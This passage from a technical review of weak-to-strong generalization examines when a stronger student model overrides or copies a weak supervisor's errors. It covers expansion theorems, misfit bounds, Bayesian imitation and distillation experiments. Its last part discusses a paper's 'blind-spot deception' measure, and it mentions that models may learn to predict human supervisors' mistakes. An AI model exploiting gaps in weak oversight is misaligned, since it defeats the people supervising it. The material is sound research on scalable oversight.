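A neural network is unlikely to be perfectly robust, since any input may have an unusual neighbour that changes the answer. Lang and colleagues therefore also prove both theorems for *η*-robust students. If a student gives an input and a random neighbour different answers 2% of the time on average, it can exceed a 10% limit on at most 20% of inputs. These versions of the theorems require a stronger form of expansion in the data, one that remains after removing a small fraction of the links between neighbours.

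The theory is at its simplest in a setting that Blum and Mitchell analysed in 1998. Imagine a supervisor that reads only the title of a review and a student that reads only the body. Assume that among reviews with the same true label, the title is unrelated to the body. Count two reviews as neighbours if they have the same body. The student can't see the titles, so it is robust everywhere, and expansion holds with *c* = 1. Theorem B.1 becomes

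*m* ≤ (*d* − *α*)/(1 − 2*α*)

If the supervisor is wrong on 20% of the reviews and the student disagrees with 26% of the labels, the student's error is at most 10%. If the student disagrees with only 20% of the labels, it is always right. The student overrides every error because nothing in the body of a review shows whether its title is misleading, and it would do so however confident the supervisor was.

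### Confidence as a reason to leave an input unlabelled

In this theory the supervisor is a function that assigns each input either a label or no label. An error made at 0.55 confidence and one made at 0.95 both belong to the mislabelled set and count equally in *α*, *d* and *c*. The 15 forced overrides in the example would be the same 15 whatever the supervisor's confidence. Under margin-weighted averaging, however, the more confident error would count for more.

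Confidence can still matter before training, when someone decides which inputs to leave unlabelled. The calibrated supervisor described earlier gave 625 labels at 0.55 confidence and 375 at 0.95. Dropping the 0.55-confidence labels removes about 281 wrong labels and 344 correct ones, leaving those inputs unlabelled. The error rate among the remaining labels falls from 30% to about 5%, with about 19 confident errors still in the training set.

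The authors use the term coverage expansion for a student that does well on inputs the supervisor left unlabelled. Theorem 4.2 says that if the student is robust on these inputs, its error there is at most the larger of *q* and

(*d* − *αc*) / (*c*(1 − 2*α*))

This time, the expansion runs from the unlabelled inputs to the labelled ones. If the student is wrong on an unlabelled input, it is also wrong on that input's correctly labelled neighbours, which raises *d*. The theorem also requires the inputs the student gets right to have enough mislabelled neighbours, which tightens the bound.

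Suppose the error rates are the same in both classes, *q* is negligible, and the student disagrees with 10% of the 375 remaining labels. If *c* is 0.8, the student is wrong on at most 8% of the 625 unlabelled inputs, whereas the discarded labels for those inputs were wrong 45% of the time. If *c* is 0.15, the bound is 69%, which is worse than guessing. *c* could be this low, since a supervisor may be unsure of certain inputs because they don't resemble the ones it is sure of.

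### The film-review experiment

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, half of them positive and half negative. Their supervisor is a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and leaves ties unlabelled. It labels only 6% of the reviews. The student is a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning.

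The neighbours are paraphrases. For example, the rule mislabels a negative review that calls the film "an incredible burden". A paraphrasing model first rewrites the review without "incredible" or "horrible", the two words the rule relies on. GPT-4 then rewrites it to call the burden "horrible", which gives the correct label. A classifier trained on true labels checks at each step that the review is still negative.

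The authors trained the student five times on different subsets of the labelled reviews, and took the lowest expansion they found and the student's highest error rates. They also ignored the term for inputs where the student isn't robust. With *b* = 0, Theorem B.1 reproduces their bounds:

| | Negative reviews (label 0) | Positive reviews (label 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error rate, *α* | 0.11 | 0.33 |
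| Expansion, *c* | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Adjusted expansion, *c*′ | 0.862 | 0.596 |
| Student's disagreement with the labels, *d* | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound from Theorem B.1 | 0.050 | 0.374 |
| Student's actual error rate | 0.04 | 0.35 |

On negative reviews, the student's disagreement is below 0.17, the limit that guarantees an improvement, and its error rate is less than half the supervisor's. On positive reviews, its disagreement exceeds the limit of 0.26, and it is slightly less accurate than the rule.

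These figures also give rough override rates. If all the worst results came from the same run, which they may not have, the student overrode about 86% of the errors on negative reviews and contradicted 3% of the correct labels. On positive reviews it overrode about 41% of the errors and contradicted 23% of the correct labels, so it corrected too few errors to make up for the correct labels it contradicted.

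The bounds are very close to the actual errors, partly because of how expansion was measured. It was measured by checking how often the trained students were right on rewritten versions of the mislabelled reviews. If rewording rarely changes a student's answers, this is nearly the same as checking how often the student was right on the mislabelled reviews themselves. The measurement also needs true labels, so it can't be used to predict which errors a student will override.

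Leaving out *b* also matters, because the bound would no longer guarantee an improvement if the student were not robust on about a quarter of the negative reviews. The lack of correction on positive reviews applies to the worst run. On average, the student got 69.1% of these reviews right (with a standard deviation of 4.6 points), while the rule got 67.1%. The experiment is more of an illustration than a test because it covers one dataset with two classes.

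A linear classifier trained on word counts with the same labels is perhaps a more telling comparison. It matched the rule's accuracy exactly, at 89.5% on the labelled negative reviews and 67.1% on the labelled positive ones, and it called every unlabelled review negative. A classifier like this can fit the labels perfectly using only the words "incredible" and "horrible", in which case a paraphrase that swaps one for the other changes its answer. The SentenceBERT student had no such easy way to fit the rule. It reached 81.8% across all test reviews, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on true labels.

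Both students received the same wrong labels from a supervisor that had no confidence to pass on, so the difference in how they treated those labels must come from the students.

### An earlier theorem on self-training

Wei, Shen, Chen and Ma had used expansion in 2020 to study self-training, in which a model learns from labels that a similar model produced. Student and teacher need not differ in strength. As Lang and colleagues restate it, their theorem starts from the teacher's errors. In each class, these must make up less than a third of the inputs, and every subset of them must have a neighbourhood at least *c* times its own size, with *c* above 3. (This is a different scale from the *c* used so far.)

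The student's training loss penalizes disagreement with the labels and changes of answer between neighbours. If neighbours always share a true label, the student's error rate is at most 2/(*c* − 1) times the teacher's. If *c* = 5 and the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, the student is wrong at most 10% of the time.

This theorem follows the links between neighbours from the mislabelled inputs to the correctly labelled ones, while Theorem B.1 follows them the other way. The links are the same, but the direction affects the numbers, because a few correctly labelled inputs may be neighbours of many mislabelled ones. Lang and colleagues measured both directions on the film reviews, after converting the earlier theorem to their own scale:

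| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion from correct labels to errors | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Expansion from errors to correct labels | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Minimum the earlier theorem needs | 0.12 | 0.49 |

The earlier theorem therefore doesn't apply to the positive reviews, at least when the neighbours are paraphrases. Theorem B.1 does apply, because it only requires *c* to be above zero, but its bound there is too weak to guarantee any correction. The earlier theorem is also poorly suited to a supervisor that often gives no label, because adapting it means counting each missing label as an error. The supervisor then has to label more than two-thirds of the inputs, but the IMDb rule labels only 6%.

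### Inputs with both easy and hard patterns

Expansion requires mislabelled inputs to have correctly labelled neighbours, but it doesn't explain where those neighbours come from. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose an explanation that distinguishes easy patterns, which both models can use, from hard patterns, which only the strong student can use. Some inputs contain only an easy pattern, some only a hard one, and some both. The overlap density is the share of inputs that contain both.

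The supervisor labels the overlapping inputs, which contain both easy and hard patterns, fairly reliably by using the easy ones. The student learns from these labels what the hard patterns mean, so it can answer inputs that contain only a hard pattern, where the supervisor is close to guessing. For example, a film review might combine the word "horrible" with an elaborate complaint about the plot. The supervisor labels it correctly because of the word, and the student learns to recognize the complaint. The student later corrects the supervisor on a review that makes the same complaint without the word.

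Shin and colleagues adapt the expansion argument to this case. They assume that correctly labelled overlapping inputs have enough neighbours among the mislabelled hard-only inputs. If the supervisor is wrong on a share *ε* of the hard-only inputs of a class and the student is fully robust, the student's error on them is at most

(its disagreement with the labels there) + *ε* − 2*cε*(1 − its disagreement with the correct labels on overlapping inputs)

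For example, let *ε* be 0.4 and *c* be 0.9. A student that disagrees with 40% of the hard-only labels and 5% of the correct overlapping ones is then wrong on at most about 12% of the hard-only inputs.

On this account, a student might override errors the supervisor was unsure about more often than confident ones, even if it never saw the supervisor's probabilities. In the simplest version of the model, a supervisor that sees no easy pattern has a confidence of exactly 0.5, and the authors use low confidence to find the inputs that contain only a hard pattern. The student corrects the most errors on these inputs. On inputs that contain only an easy pattern, the supervisor may be confident in its errors, and the student learns the same pattern. A correlation between confidence and copying would therefore fit this account as well as the margin view.

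To test the idea, Shin and colleagues built an algorithm that treats inputs with low supervisor confidence as hard-only. It then treats the remaining inputs whose internal representations most resemble those of the hard-only inputs as overlapping. They trained students on sets with between 0% and 100% overlapping inputs. One series of experiments used 19 language datasets, with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters as the supervisor and a Llama 3 model of 8 billion as the student. The other used nine datasets, with a program that combines hand-written rules as the supervisor and a small neural network as the student.

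The student's accuracy generally rose with the proportion of overlapping inputs. The authors describe a low range where the student does worse than its supervisor, a middle range where it does about as well or slightly better, and a high range where it approaches a student trained on true labels. Not every dataset shows this whole pattern. When overlapping inputs are scarce, a training set with a high proportion of them is also small, which tends to lower the student's accuracy.

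Increasing the share of overlapping inputs also reduces the share on which the supervisor was unsure. This presumably makes the labels more accurate, which alone could help the student. The experiment shows that the algorithm chooses inputs that make better training data, but it is less clear that they do so by teaching hard patterns.

More direct evidence comes from a simulation in which the researchers chose which patterns each input contained and hid the hard patterns from the supervisor. They kept 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only training inputs and added overlapping inputs five at a time. Most of the student's improvement over the supervisor came on hard-only inputs, as their account predicts. On easy-only inputs, the student was initially worse than the supervisor because of wrong labels elsewhere in the training set, but it gradually caught up. On overlapping inputs, it was also worse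 at first but eventually overtook the supervisor, so a student that has learned the hard pattern can correct some errors even where an easy pattern is present.

### Nearest neighbours as a way to find wrong labels

If a student overrides errors because of correctly labelled neighbours, it seems natural to use those neighbours directly, either by replacing each label with the majority label among similar inputs or by dropping labels that differ from that majority. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried both methods and reported the results in a blog post. They used the same supervisor and student as Shin and colleagues, on 21 language datasets where there was room for improvement.

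The team used the pretrained student's activations at layer 16 of 32, before any training on the task, to find the 50 nearest neighbours of each input. They combined the supervisor's labels on these neighbours into a prediction. In one experiment, this prediction was the final answer on test inputs. In another, it replaced the supervisor's label in the student's training data. In a third, they removed the 10% of training inputs where the prediction disagreed most with the supervisor's label. They also ran versions with a linear classifier in place of nearest neighbours, and one that filtered the data with TopoFilter, an existing method for removing doubtful labels.

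All of these did worse overall than training the student on the supervisor's labels. They did better on some datasets but poorly on many. Other layers and numbers of neighbours were not clearly better. On most datasets the predictions got steadily worse as the number of neighbours grew, although on a few they kept improving beyond 50.

This is a setback for anyone hoping to turn the theory into a method, but it doesn't contradict Theorem B.1, which is about a student that gives neighbours the same answer, not about a vote among them. Suppose a wrongly labelled example has 50 nearest neighbours, 20 with correct labels and 30 with wrong ones. A vote would keep the wrong label, but a robust student might still override it, because the 20 have other correctly labelled neighbours of their own, and the student may have learned the right answer from those.

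The student used for comparison may also have already learned much of the information in its neighbours' labels, because ordinary training encourages similar answers for inputs that the model represents similarly. If training had already corrected most of the errors that the vote could find, relabelling would mainly add new mistakes, and filtering would mainly remove useful examples. EleutherAI draws the related conclusion that ordinary training may already be close to eliciting everything the student knows about these tasks.

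The choice of neighbourhood is probably the weakest point. Lang and colleagues took care that a review and its paraphrase had the same true label. But texts may be close in a pretrained model's activations because they share a topic or format, so their true labels may differ. In the datasets made from multiple-choice questions, two yes-or-no items about the same question share most of their text but can have opposite true labels. If such items end up as neighbours, a vote mixes right and wrong answers for the item being judged, even when every label is correct.

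The theory would be impossible to refute if people blamed the neighbourhood after every failure. The theorems hold for any neighbourhood, so how informative they are depends on the neighbourhood someone specifies before looking at the results. EleutherAI didn't measure expansion, so its experiments can't distinguish a dataset where mislabelled inputs lack correctly labelled neighbours from one where those neighbours exist but can't be found from the activations. A fairer test would fix one definition of neighbours, measure expansion on all 21 datasets using the true labels, and check whether students override more errors where expansion is higher.

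## The view that the student's ability to reproduce the error decides

Suppose a supervisor wrongly answers "yes" to every unusually long question. These mistakes follow a simple rule, and a student that can detect length can learn it. Another supervisor might make just as many mistakes on questions that have nothing in common. A student could reproduce those only by memorizing each one, which wouldn't help it reproduce the supervisor's mistakes on new questions. If the student's ability to reproduce an error is what matters, the student will copy the mistakes on long questions and override the scattered ones, however confident the supervisor was.

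This view overlaps with the neighbour-based explanation. A mislabelled long question tends to have long neighbours with the same wrong label, while a scattered error usually has correctly labelled neighbours. But Lang and colleagues assume that the student answers neighbours alike, whereas the errors a student can reproduce also depend on how it represents the inputs, how large it is, how long it trains and how many labels it sees.

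### Agreement with the supervisor's errors

Burns and colleagues measured how often each student gave the same test answers as its supervisor. After plain fine-tuning, agreement was high and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. With two possible answers, this happens only if the student repeats the supervisor's errors on more questions than it contradicts the supervisor's correct answers. Unrelated mistakes would produce less agreement, so the models' errors must have overlapped, though probably in part because some questions are hard for both.

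The researchers then separated the items the supervisor got right from those it got wrong. On the language tasks, larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students. This surprised them, because a larger student has more capacity to imitate and none of these students stopped training early. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when fine-tuning data is fairly limited.

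On a yes-or-no task, agreeing with an error is the same as being wrong, so the finding means that larger students were more accurate on the items their supervisors got wrong. A simpler explanation may be that they knew more of the answers. The result counts against the idea that a student with more capacity will use it to copy more mistakes, but it doesn't establish that the mistakes were hard to fit.

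Students also seemed to copy more errors as training went on. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the preference data often rose and then fell well before it had seen every training example once. Stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points on this data and 15 on the language tasks. On the language tasks, PGR was also 10 points higher than when the weak labels were used to decide when to stop.

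Nobody can use this as a training method without true labels, but it bears on the role of confidence. The supervisor's labels don't change during training, so if a student overrides an error early on and copies it at the end, the supervisor's confidence in that error was the same at both points. Confidence might still affect how soon the student copies each error, and the accuracy curves can't rule this out because they don't separate confident errors from unsure ones.

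### Errors with and without a pattern

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues controlled how easily the student could reproduce the errors. They used SciQ, a dataset of science questions, and the features that a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family computes for each item. The supervisor was a linear classifier that used only some of these features. It trained on 10,000 items with true labels and then gave hard labels to another 13,000. The student, also a linear classifier, had access to all the supervisor's features and more. By ignoring the extra features, it could in principle reproduce every answer the supervisor gave, right or wrong.

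This student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it had copied many of the errors. It still disagreed sometimes, probably because it had limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

The researchers then flipped some of the true labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisor's. A student trained on these labels was much more accurate than the labels themselves. It can't have agreed with them very often on new items, because it couldn't predict which labels had been flipped. If the labels were 70% accurate and the student 90%, for example, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of items.

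Finally, the researchers combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student, which used all the features, ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. It had removed the random errors but apparently kept the systematic ones. For example, if a supervisor is 80% accurate and 15% of its labels are flipped, the resulting labels are 71% accurate. A student that exactly reproduces the supervisor's original labels is then 80% accurate and agrees with the flipped labels 85% of the time. It is nine points more accurate than the labels it was trained on, even though it corrects none of the supervisor's own mistakes.

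The students received hard labels, so confidence could not have affected these results directly. But random flips are an extreme case, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of learnable patterns from that of neighbours, because a randomly flipped label usually has correctly labelled neighbours too.

Burns and colleagues tried a wider range of errors on the language tasks. They flipped the true labels of the longest inputs, the shortest inputs, or the inputs on which a strong model trained on true labels was least sure or most confidently correct. Each set had the same error rate as a real weak supervisor, but the results varied widely. Students overfitted to errors on the longest inputs much faster than to a real supervisor's errors. With random errors, their accuracy often improved throughout training. If the flipped labels were all hard labels, as seems likely, the supervisor's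 confidence can't explain these differences.

The researchers also added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, so the student could imitate the supervisor just by reading the answer there. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. This is the clearest evidence that ease of imitation matters in its own right, because the prompts changed while the supervisor's labels and its confidence in them did not. The case is artificial, though, because students don't normally see the supervisor's answer to the question they are being tested on.

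Making imitation harder doesn't always help. When the researchers added random noise to a real supervisor's labels, students matched the labels less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. The mixed-error experiment suggests this is because a student can learn to ignore random noise, but the supervisor's systematic errors remain in the labels.

### Misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a theorem about how much a student gains from what it fails to fit. It concerns regression, where models predict numbers, so it doesn't count overrides directly. They define misfit as the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's. Under certain conditions,

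student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where each error is the average squared difference from the truth. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

The theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth, and that training finds the function closest to the supervisor's predictions among those the student can represent. It also assumes that these functions form a convex set, meaning that the student can represent any weighted average of two of them. This is true when fine-tuning changes only the last linear layer of a network, but not generally when it changes the whole network.

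The proof treats the functions available to the student as a region that contains the truth, and the supervisor as a point outside it. Training takes the student to the point of the region nearest the supervisor. Because the region is convex, the lines from the trained student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which are the misfit and the student's error.

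In Charikar and colleagues' synthetic experiments, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. They also predicted properties of molecules, using a pretrained chemistry model as the student and much smaller models as supervisors. On one dataset, they compared students trained by eight supervisors. The student with the lowest value of supervisor's error minus misfit was also the most accurate. That value was 0.90 and the student's actual error was 1.07, a gap that can occur when the student can't represent the truth exactly or has limited data.

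Misfit corresponds to a gain in accuracy only if what the student fails to fit is mostly error. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the student had the worse representation, misfit roughly matched the loss in accuracy. The same happened without a swap when they pretrained both models on so little data that the larger one learned the worse representation.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to cross-entropy loss, and so to classification. They consider weighted averages of several strong models when the functions available to the student don't form a convex set. This adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. The gain is an improvement in average loss, so the theorem doesn't identify which errors the student overrides.

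*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) criticizes such analyses because they assume that the student can represent the truth but don't explain why it usually has to be larger than its supervisor. The criticism is fair, since misfit alone might seem to favour a small student, which can fit less. A useful student must be able to represent the truth but not the supervisor's errors, and a larger pretrained model may be better at representing the truth without being any better at representing those errors.

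### The part of the error that reaches the student

Li and Cai go further for linear students under squared loss. Let *f* be the truth and *e* the supervisor's error, so that the student trains on *f* + *e*. A fixed linear rule *T*, the student's learning operator, maps these labels to the trained student's predictions. The student therefore predicts *Tf* + *Te*, so it inherits only *Te* of the supervisor's error.

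In the simplest case, the student learns the closest function it can represent. It then reproduces the part of *e* that it can represent and drops the rest, so

student's error = its error if trained on true labels + the squared size of the part of *e* it can represent

If the student can represent the truth, its error after training on true labels is zero, and its gain equals the misfit.

In an example by Li and Cai, the supervisor's error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. For instance, the supervisor's error might have two parts, of sizes 4 and 1, and the student might have an error of 2 even with true labels. If the student can represent only the smaller part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the supervisor's. The supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine which happens.

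The student can't always find out from the labels either, as another of their examples shows. Each input has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. Its supervisor predicts 2*u* + *z* + *v*, so the student learns 2*u* + *z*, and the misfit is 1. There are two possible truths:

| Truth | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
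|---|---|---|---|
| ½*u* + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| −½*u* − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |

The labels, the student and the misfit are the same in both rows. The student drops *v* because it can't represent it, which helps if the supervisor was wrong about *v* and hurts if the supervisor was right. Similarly, a student in a classification task might override correct labels as well as wrong ones when it can't reproduce the pattern behind them.

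A student's ability to reproduce something is often a matter of degree. *What Makes a Strong Model* (2026) finds that in high-dimensional linear regression, a student inherits all of the teacher's error along the directions it has learned and much less of it along the others. Stopping training early can have a similar effect. In a simplified model of networks with random features, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) finds that a student whose training stops in time learns the parts of the teacher's predictions that are no more complex than the target, while the more complex parts of its own predictions hardly change from their starting values.

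### Similar models and shared mistakes

The learning operator of a large language model is hard to write down. A rough substitute is to check how similarly the supervisor and student answer before the student trains on any weak labels. If their mistakes are already alike, the supervisor's errors should be easy for the student to reproduce.

Goel and colleagues did this for 12 pairs of language models, combining four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion. They used 15 of the language tasks from the OpenAI study. Their similarity score is

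(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would show. For example, two models that are both 80% accurate would agree on 68% of yes-or-no items by chance. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues calculate the score from the models' probabilities rather than just their chosen answers.

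The less similar the two models were, the more the student improved on its original accuracy (*r* = −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects the accuracy gap between student and supervisor. After Goel and colleagues controlled for that gap, the correlation was −0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the remaining variation. They note that they haven't shown that similarity causes smaller gains.

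On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, while the students started at 75.1% accuracy and reached 82.5% after training on weak labels. With true labels the students reached 86.3%. Goel and colleagues then looked at items where the supervisor and the student trained on true labels disagreed. When the supervisor was wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it copied the other 28.1% of these errors. When the supervisor was right, the student trained on weak labels followed it 42.2% of the time.

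The student followed the supervisor more often on items where the supervisor was right, even though the version trained on true labels disagreed with the supervisor on all of them, so the student wasn't just relying on its prior knowledge. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the student was probably less confident on items that the version trained on true labels got wrong. The override rate of 71.9% may also be higher than it would be with plain fine-tuning, because these students trained with a loss that reinforces their own confidence.

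These results are only indirect evidence for the view that students copy the errors they can easily reproduce. A student may answer quite differently from its supervisor before training and could still learn the supervisor's mistakes quickly, for example if the mistakes all occur on long questions. Dissimilar models also tend to know different things, which would increase the gain even if the student copied just as many errors.

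### The Bayesian objection

If a student overrides errors because it can't reproduce them, a sufficiently strong student should override none. Suppose the student can represent every rule the weak supervisor might be following. One of those rules predicts all the labels, including the wrong ones. A Bayesian student would come to favour that rule as it saw more labels, and would end up imitating the supervisor. Bayesian methods normally work best when one of the available hypotheses fits the data well, but here such a hypothesis would lead the student to copy errors.

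Some invented numbers illustrate how fast this could happen. Suppose 70% of the labels are right, and the student considers two hypotheses. The first is that the labels are the truth with 30% random noise, and the second is that they follow the supervisor's rule, which predicts each label with 99% probability. A correct label multiplies the odds in favour of the supervisor's rule by 0.99/0.7, and a wrong one multiplies them by 0.99/0.3. On average, the odds grow by a factor of about 1.8 per label.

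The number of labels the student needs then depends on how unlikely it considered the rule at the start. If the starting odds against the rule are one million to one, as they roughly might be for a rule with a 20-bit description, the rule becomes more probable than the truth after about 23 labels. If describing the supervisor takes a million bits, because its errors depend on the details of a neural network, the student needs about 1.15 million labels. On this picture, a student can learn simple systematic errors from very little data while overriding complicated ones.

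Another reason a somewhat stronger student might not learn to imitate the weak model exactly is that the weak model can be a mixture of hypotheses, and the student may have each hypothesis without having the mixture. For example, suppose the weak model assigns equal probability to a coin always landing heads and always landing tails. If the model is queried separately for each toss, its labels will look like a random sequence of heads and tails. A student that has only the "always heads" and "always tails" hypotheses can't fit that sequence. But this only means that the student has to be much stronger before the objection applies.

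One proposed answer is to change how the student learns from the labels. In an ordinary Bayesian update, the student treats each label as something that definitely happened and has to be explained. It could instead treat each label as virtual evidence, which shifts the odds by a limited amount that grows with the label's confidence. This alone would only slow imitation, so the labels' total influence also needs a limit, with each new label counting for less. If all the labels together can change the odds by at most a factor of a million, a hypothesis that starts at a billion to one against will still be at least a thousand to one against.

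Such a limit would stop the student from copying its supervisor exactly, but someone would have to choose it without knowing which labels are wrong. A tight limit would also prevent the student from learning much from the correct labels, and the student might still copy a simple systematic error because it can be learned from so little evidence. Giving more weight to confident labels would make confident systematic errors particularly hard to override.

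The evidence on this objection is mixed so far. The objection would predict that larger students copy more errors, but Burns and colleagues found that they copied fewer. However, accuracy drops late in training, as one would expect if students gradually learn the supervisor's errors. The number of labels matters too. In one model analysed in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, teacher and student are linear regressions with the same capacity, and both train to convergence without regularization. The student can still beat the teacher, but only with an intermediate number of labels, because too few don't teach it enough and too many let it reproduce the teacher's noise. According to the paper, Busbridge and colleagues found in 2025 that large language models trained on a teacher's outputs also stop benefiting as the number of examples grows, and eventually overfit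 to the teacher.

In another model from the same paper, the student has more features than the teacher. If the number of features rather than labels limits the student, extra labels help it. So more data doesn't always lead to more imitation, at least while something else prevents the student from reproducing the errors.

The objection may be more serious for human supervisors. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, whereas their own students may have lacked features useful for imitating a small language model. In terms of the Bayesian example, a model that already represents well what people tend to say would need far fewer labels to learn to predict its human supervisor's mistakes.

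### Confident random errors and unsure systematic ones

If what matters is whether the student can reproduce an error, a student should override a random error even if the supervisor gave it 0.95 confidence, and should copy a systematic one even at 0.55. The margin view predicts that the student will copy the first and override the second. The linear theory suggests how the two effects might combine when students receive soft labels.

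Suppose the truth has a score of +1 on some yes-or-no items and the student can represent it. A supervisor that is wrong at 0.55 confidence gives a score of −0.1, which is 1.1 too low, and one that is wrong at 0.95 gives −0.9, which is 1.9 too low. If the student reproduces only a share of this error, its own score is +1 minus that share of 1.1 or 1.9:

| Share of the error reproduced | Student's score, error at 0.55 | Student's score, error at 0.95 |
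|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.78 | +0.62 |
| 70% | +0.23 | −0.33 |
| 95% | −0.045 | −0.805 |

The student overrides both errors if it reproduces less than 53% of each and copies both if it reproduces more than 91%. Confidence affects the outcome only between these limits. The student overrides a random error even at 0.95 confidence, because it reproduces perhaps 20% of it. It copies a systematic error at 0.55 confidence if it reproduces almost all of it, but by such a small margin that a little more regularization could reverse the answer. With hard labels, the supervisor's score is −1 for both errors, so the student copies either one if it reproduces more than half of it, regardless of confidence.

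Testing this would require errors that vary independently in confidence and in how easily the student can learn them. In real supervisors the two may go together. A supervisor that has learned a misleading rule, such as one based on the word "incredible" in film reviews, may apply it confidently and be unsure mainly where it has found no rule. Its confident errors would then also be easier to learn, and students might copy them more often for either reason.

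## Are unsure errors overridden more often than confident ones?

Few studies have tested this directly by sorting a supervisor's errors by its confidence and counting how many the student overrides in each group. Burns and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both measured how often students copied their supervisors' errors, but their figures don't separate unsure errors from confident ones. The closest evidence comes from studies that sorted something else, such as all of a teacher's answers or only the student's mistakes. It suggests that students move away from unsure labels more readily, at least in image classification, but it doesn't establish that low confidence is the reason.

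### The closest measurements

Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, studied how a student's confidence differs from its teacher's after training on the teacher's soft labels. For each input, they compared the probabilities that the teacher and the trained student gave to the teacher's chosen answer. They did this in more than 25 settings, using four image datasets and several text classification tasks, and the student and teacher had the same architecture in only some of the settings. In ordinary distillation like this, the student usually has no more capacity than the teacher, so the results may not carry over to strong students.

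In every image setting, the student gave many of the teacher's low-confidence answers an even lower probability. On most datasets this happened even on the training inputs, even though the student had trained on exactly those probabilities. On CIFAR-10 the drop was slight on training inputs and clear on test inputs. In most language settings, the student instead became even more confident than the teacher where the teacher was already confident.

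A student can give the teacher's answer a lower probability without overriding it. If the teacher gives its answer 0.40 on a 100-class problem and the student gives it 0.30, it may still be the student's top choice. On a yes-or-no question, though, a small drop is enough to change an unsure answer. Nagarajan and colleagues measured confidence in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A drop of 0.5 on that scale takes 0.55 down to 0.43, which is an override, but takes 0.95 only to 0.92. So even a student that lowered the log-odds of every teacher answer by the same amount would override more of the unsure ones.

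The comparison also covers all the teacher's answers, and many unsure answers are right. The calibrated supervisor in the earlier example gave 625 labels at 0.55 confidence, of which 344 were correct and 281 wrong. A student that contradicted 30% of them at random would correct about 84 errors but get about 103 correctly labeled items wrong. Its override rate on unsure errors would be high, but it would be less accurate than if it had followed every label.

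Nagarajan and colleagues trace the pattern to gradient descent, which in linear regression learns the directions in which the data vary most first. After training for a time *t*, a model has learned a share 1 − e^(−*λt*) of its target along a direction whose variation is *λ*. A student's target is the teacher's output, so the share it learns of the teacher's original target is the product of two such shares. If both train for *t* = 1, the teacher learns 86% of the target and the student 75% along a direction with *λ* = 2. Along one with *λ* = 0.2, the teacher learns 18% and the student only 3%. Less training alone doesn't explain the student's 3%, because when the teacher had learned 75% along the first direction, it had already learned 13% along the second.

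The researchers argue that this bias explains both the exaggerated confidence and the student's better accuracy. If they are right, a teacher may be unsure of an answer because it depends on minor directions, and the student may drop it for the same reason. The low probability in the label would then be a sign of what makes the student disagree, and possibly also a cause of the disagreement.

*Multistage Collaborative Knowledge Distillation from a Large Language Model* (2023) splits held-out sentences into two halves by how well the teacher, a large language model, scored on them. With enough training data, in this case 4,000 of the teacher's outputs, the student almost matched the teacher on its best half and beat it on its worst half. Some of the gain on the worst half is a selection effect. If two models are equally good but make unrelated mistakes, each will look better on the sentences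 where the other did worst. But the same effect should make the student look much worse on the teacher's best half, and it was only slightly worse there. The student therefore seems to have corrected real mistakes, but the split is based on the teacher's scores rather than its confidence, so it doesn't show whether the teacher was unsure of them.

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) groups items by the supervisor's uncertainty. The researchers divided two datasets of human preferences between chatbot replies into three equal parts. They trained a weak model on the human labels in one part, used it to relabel another part for the strong student, and tested both models on the third. Each model's score measures how strongly it prefers the reply that people chose, so a score below 0.5 is a mistake. The researchers then calculated the share of the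 student's mistakes on which the student was confident while the supervisor's score was close to 0.5.

They call this share "blind-spot deception", which is a strong term for confident mistakes. Students do sometimes make confident mistakes where their supervisor was unsure. These mistakes were most closely associated with how much the student's own scores varied. But the measure is based on the student's mistakes, whereas an override rate is based on the supervisor's, so the measure also includes items that the supervisor got narrowly right and the student got wrong.

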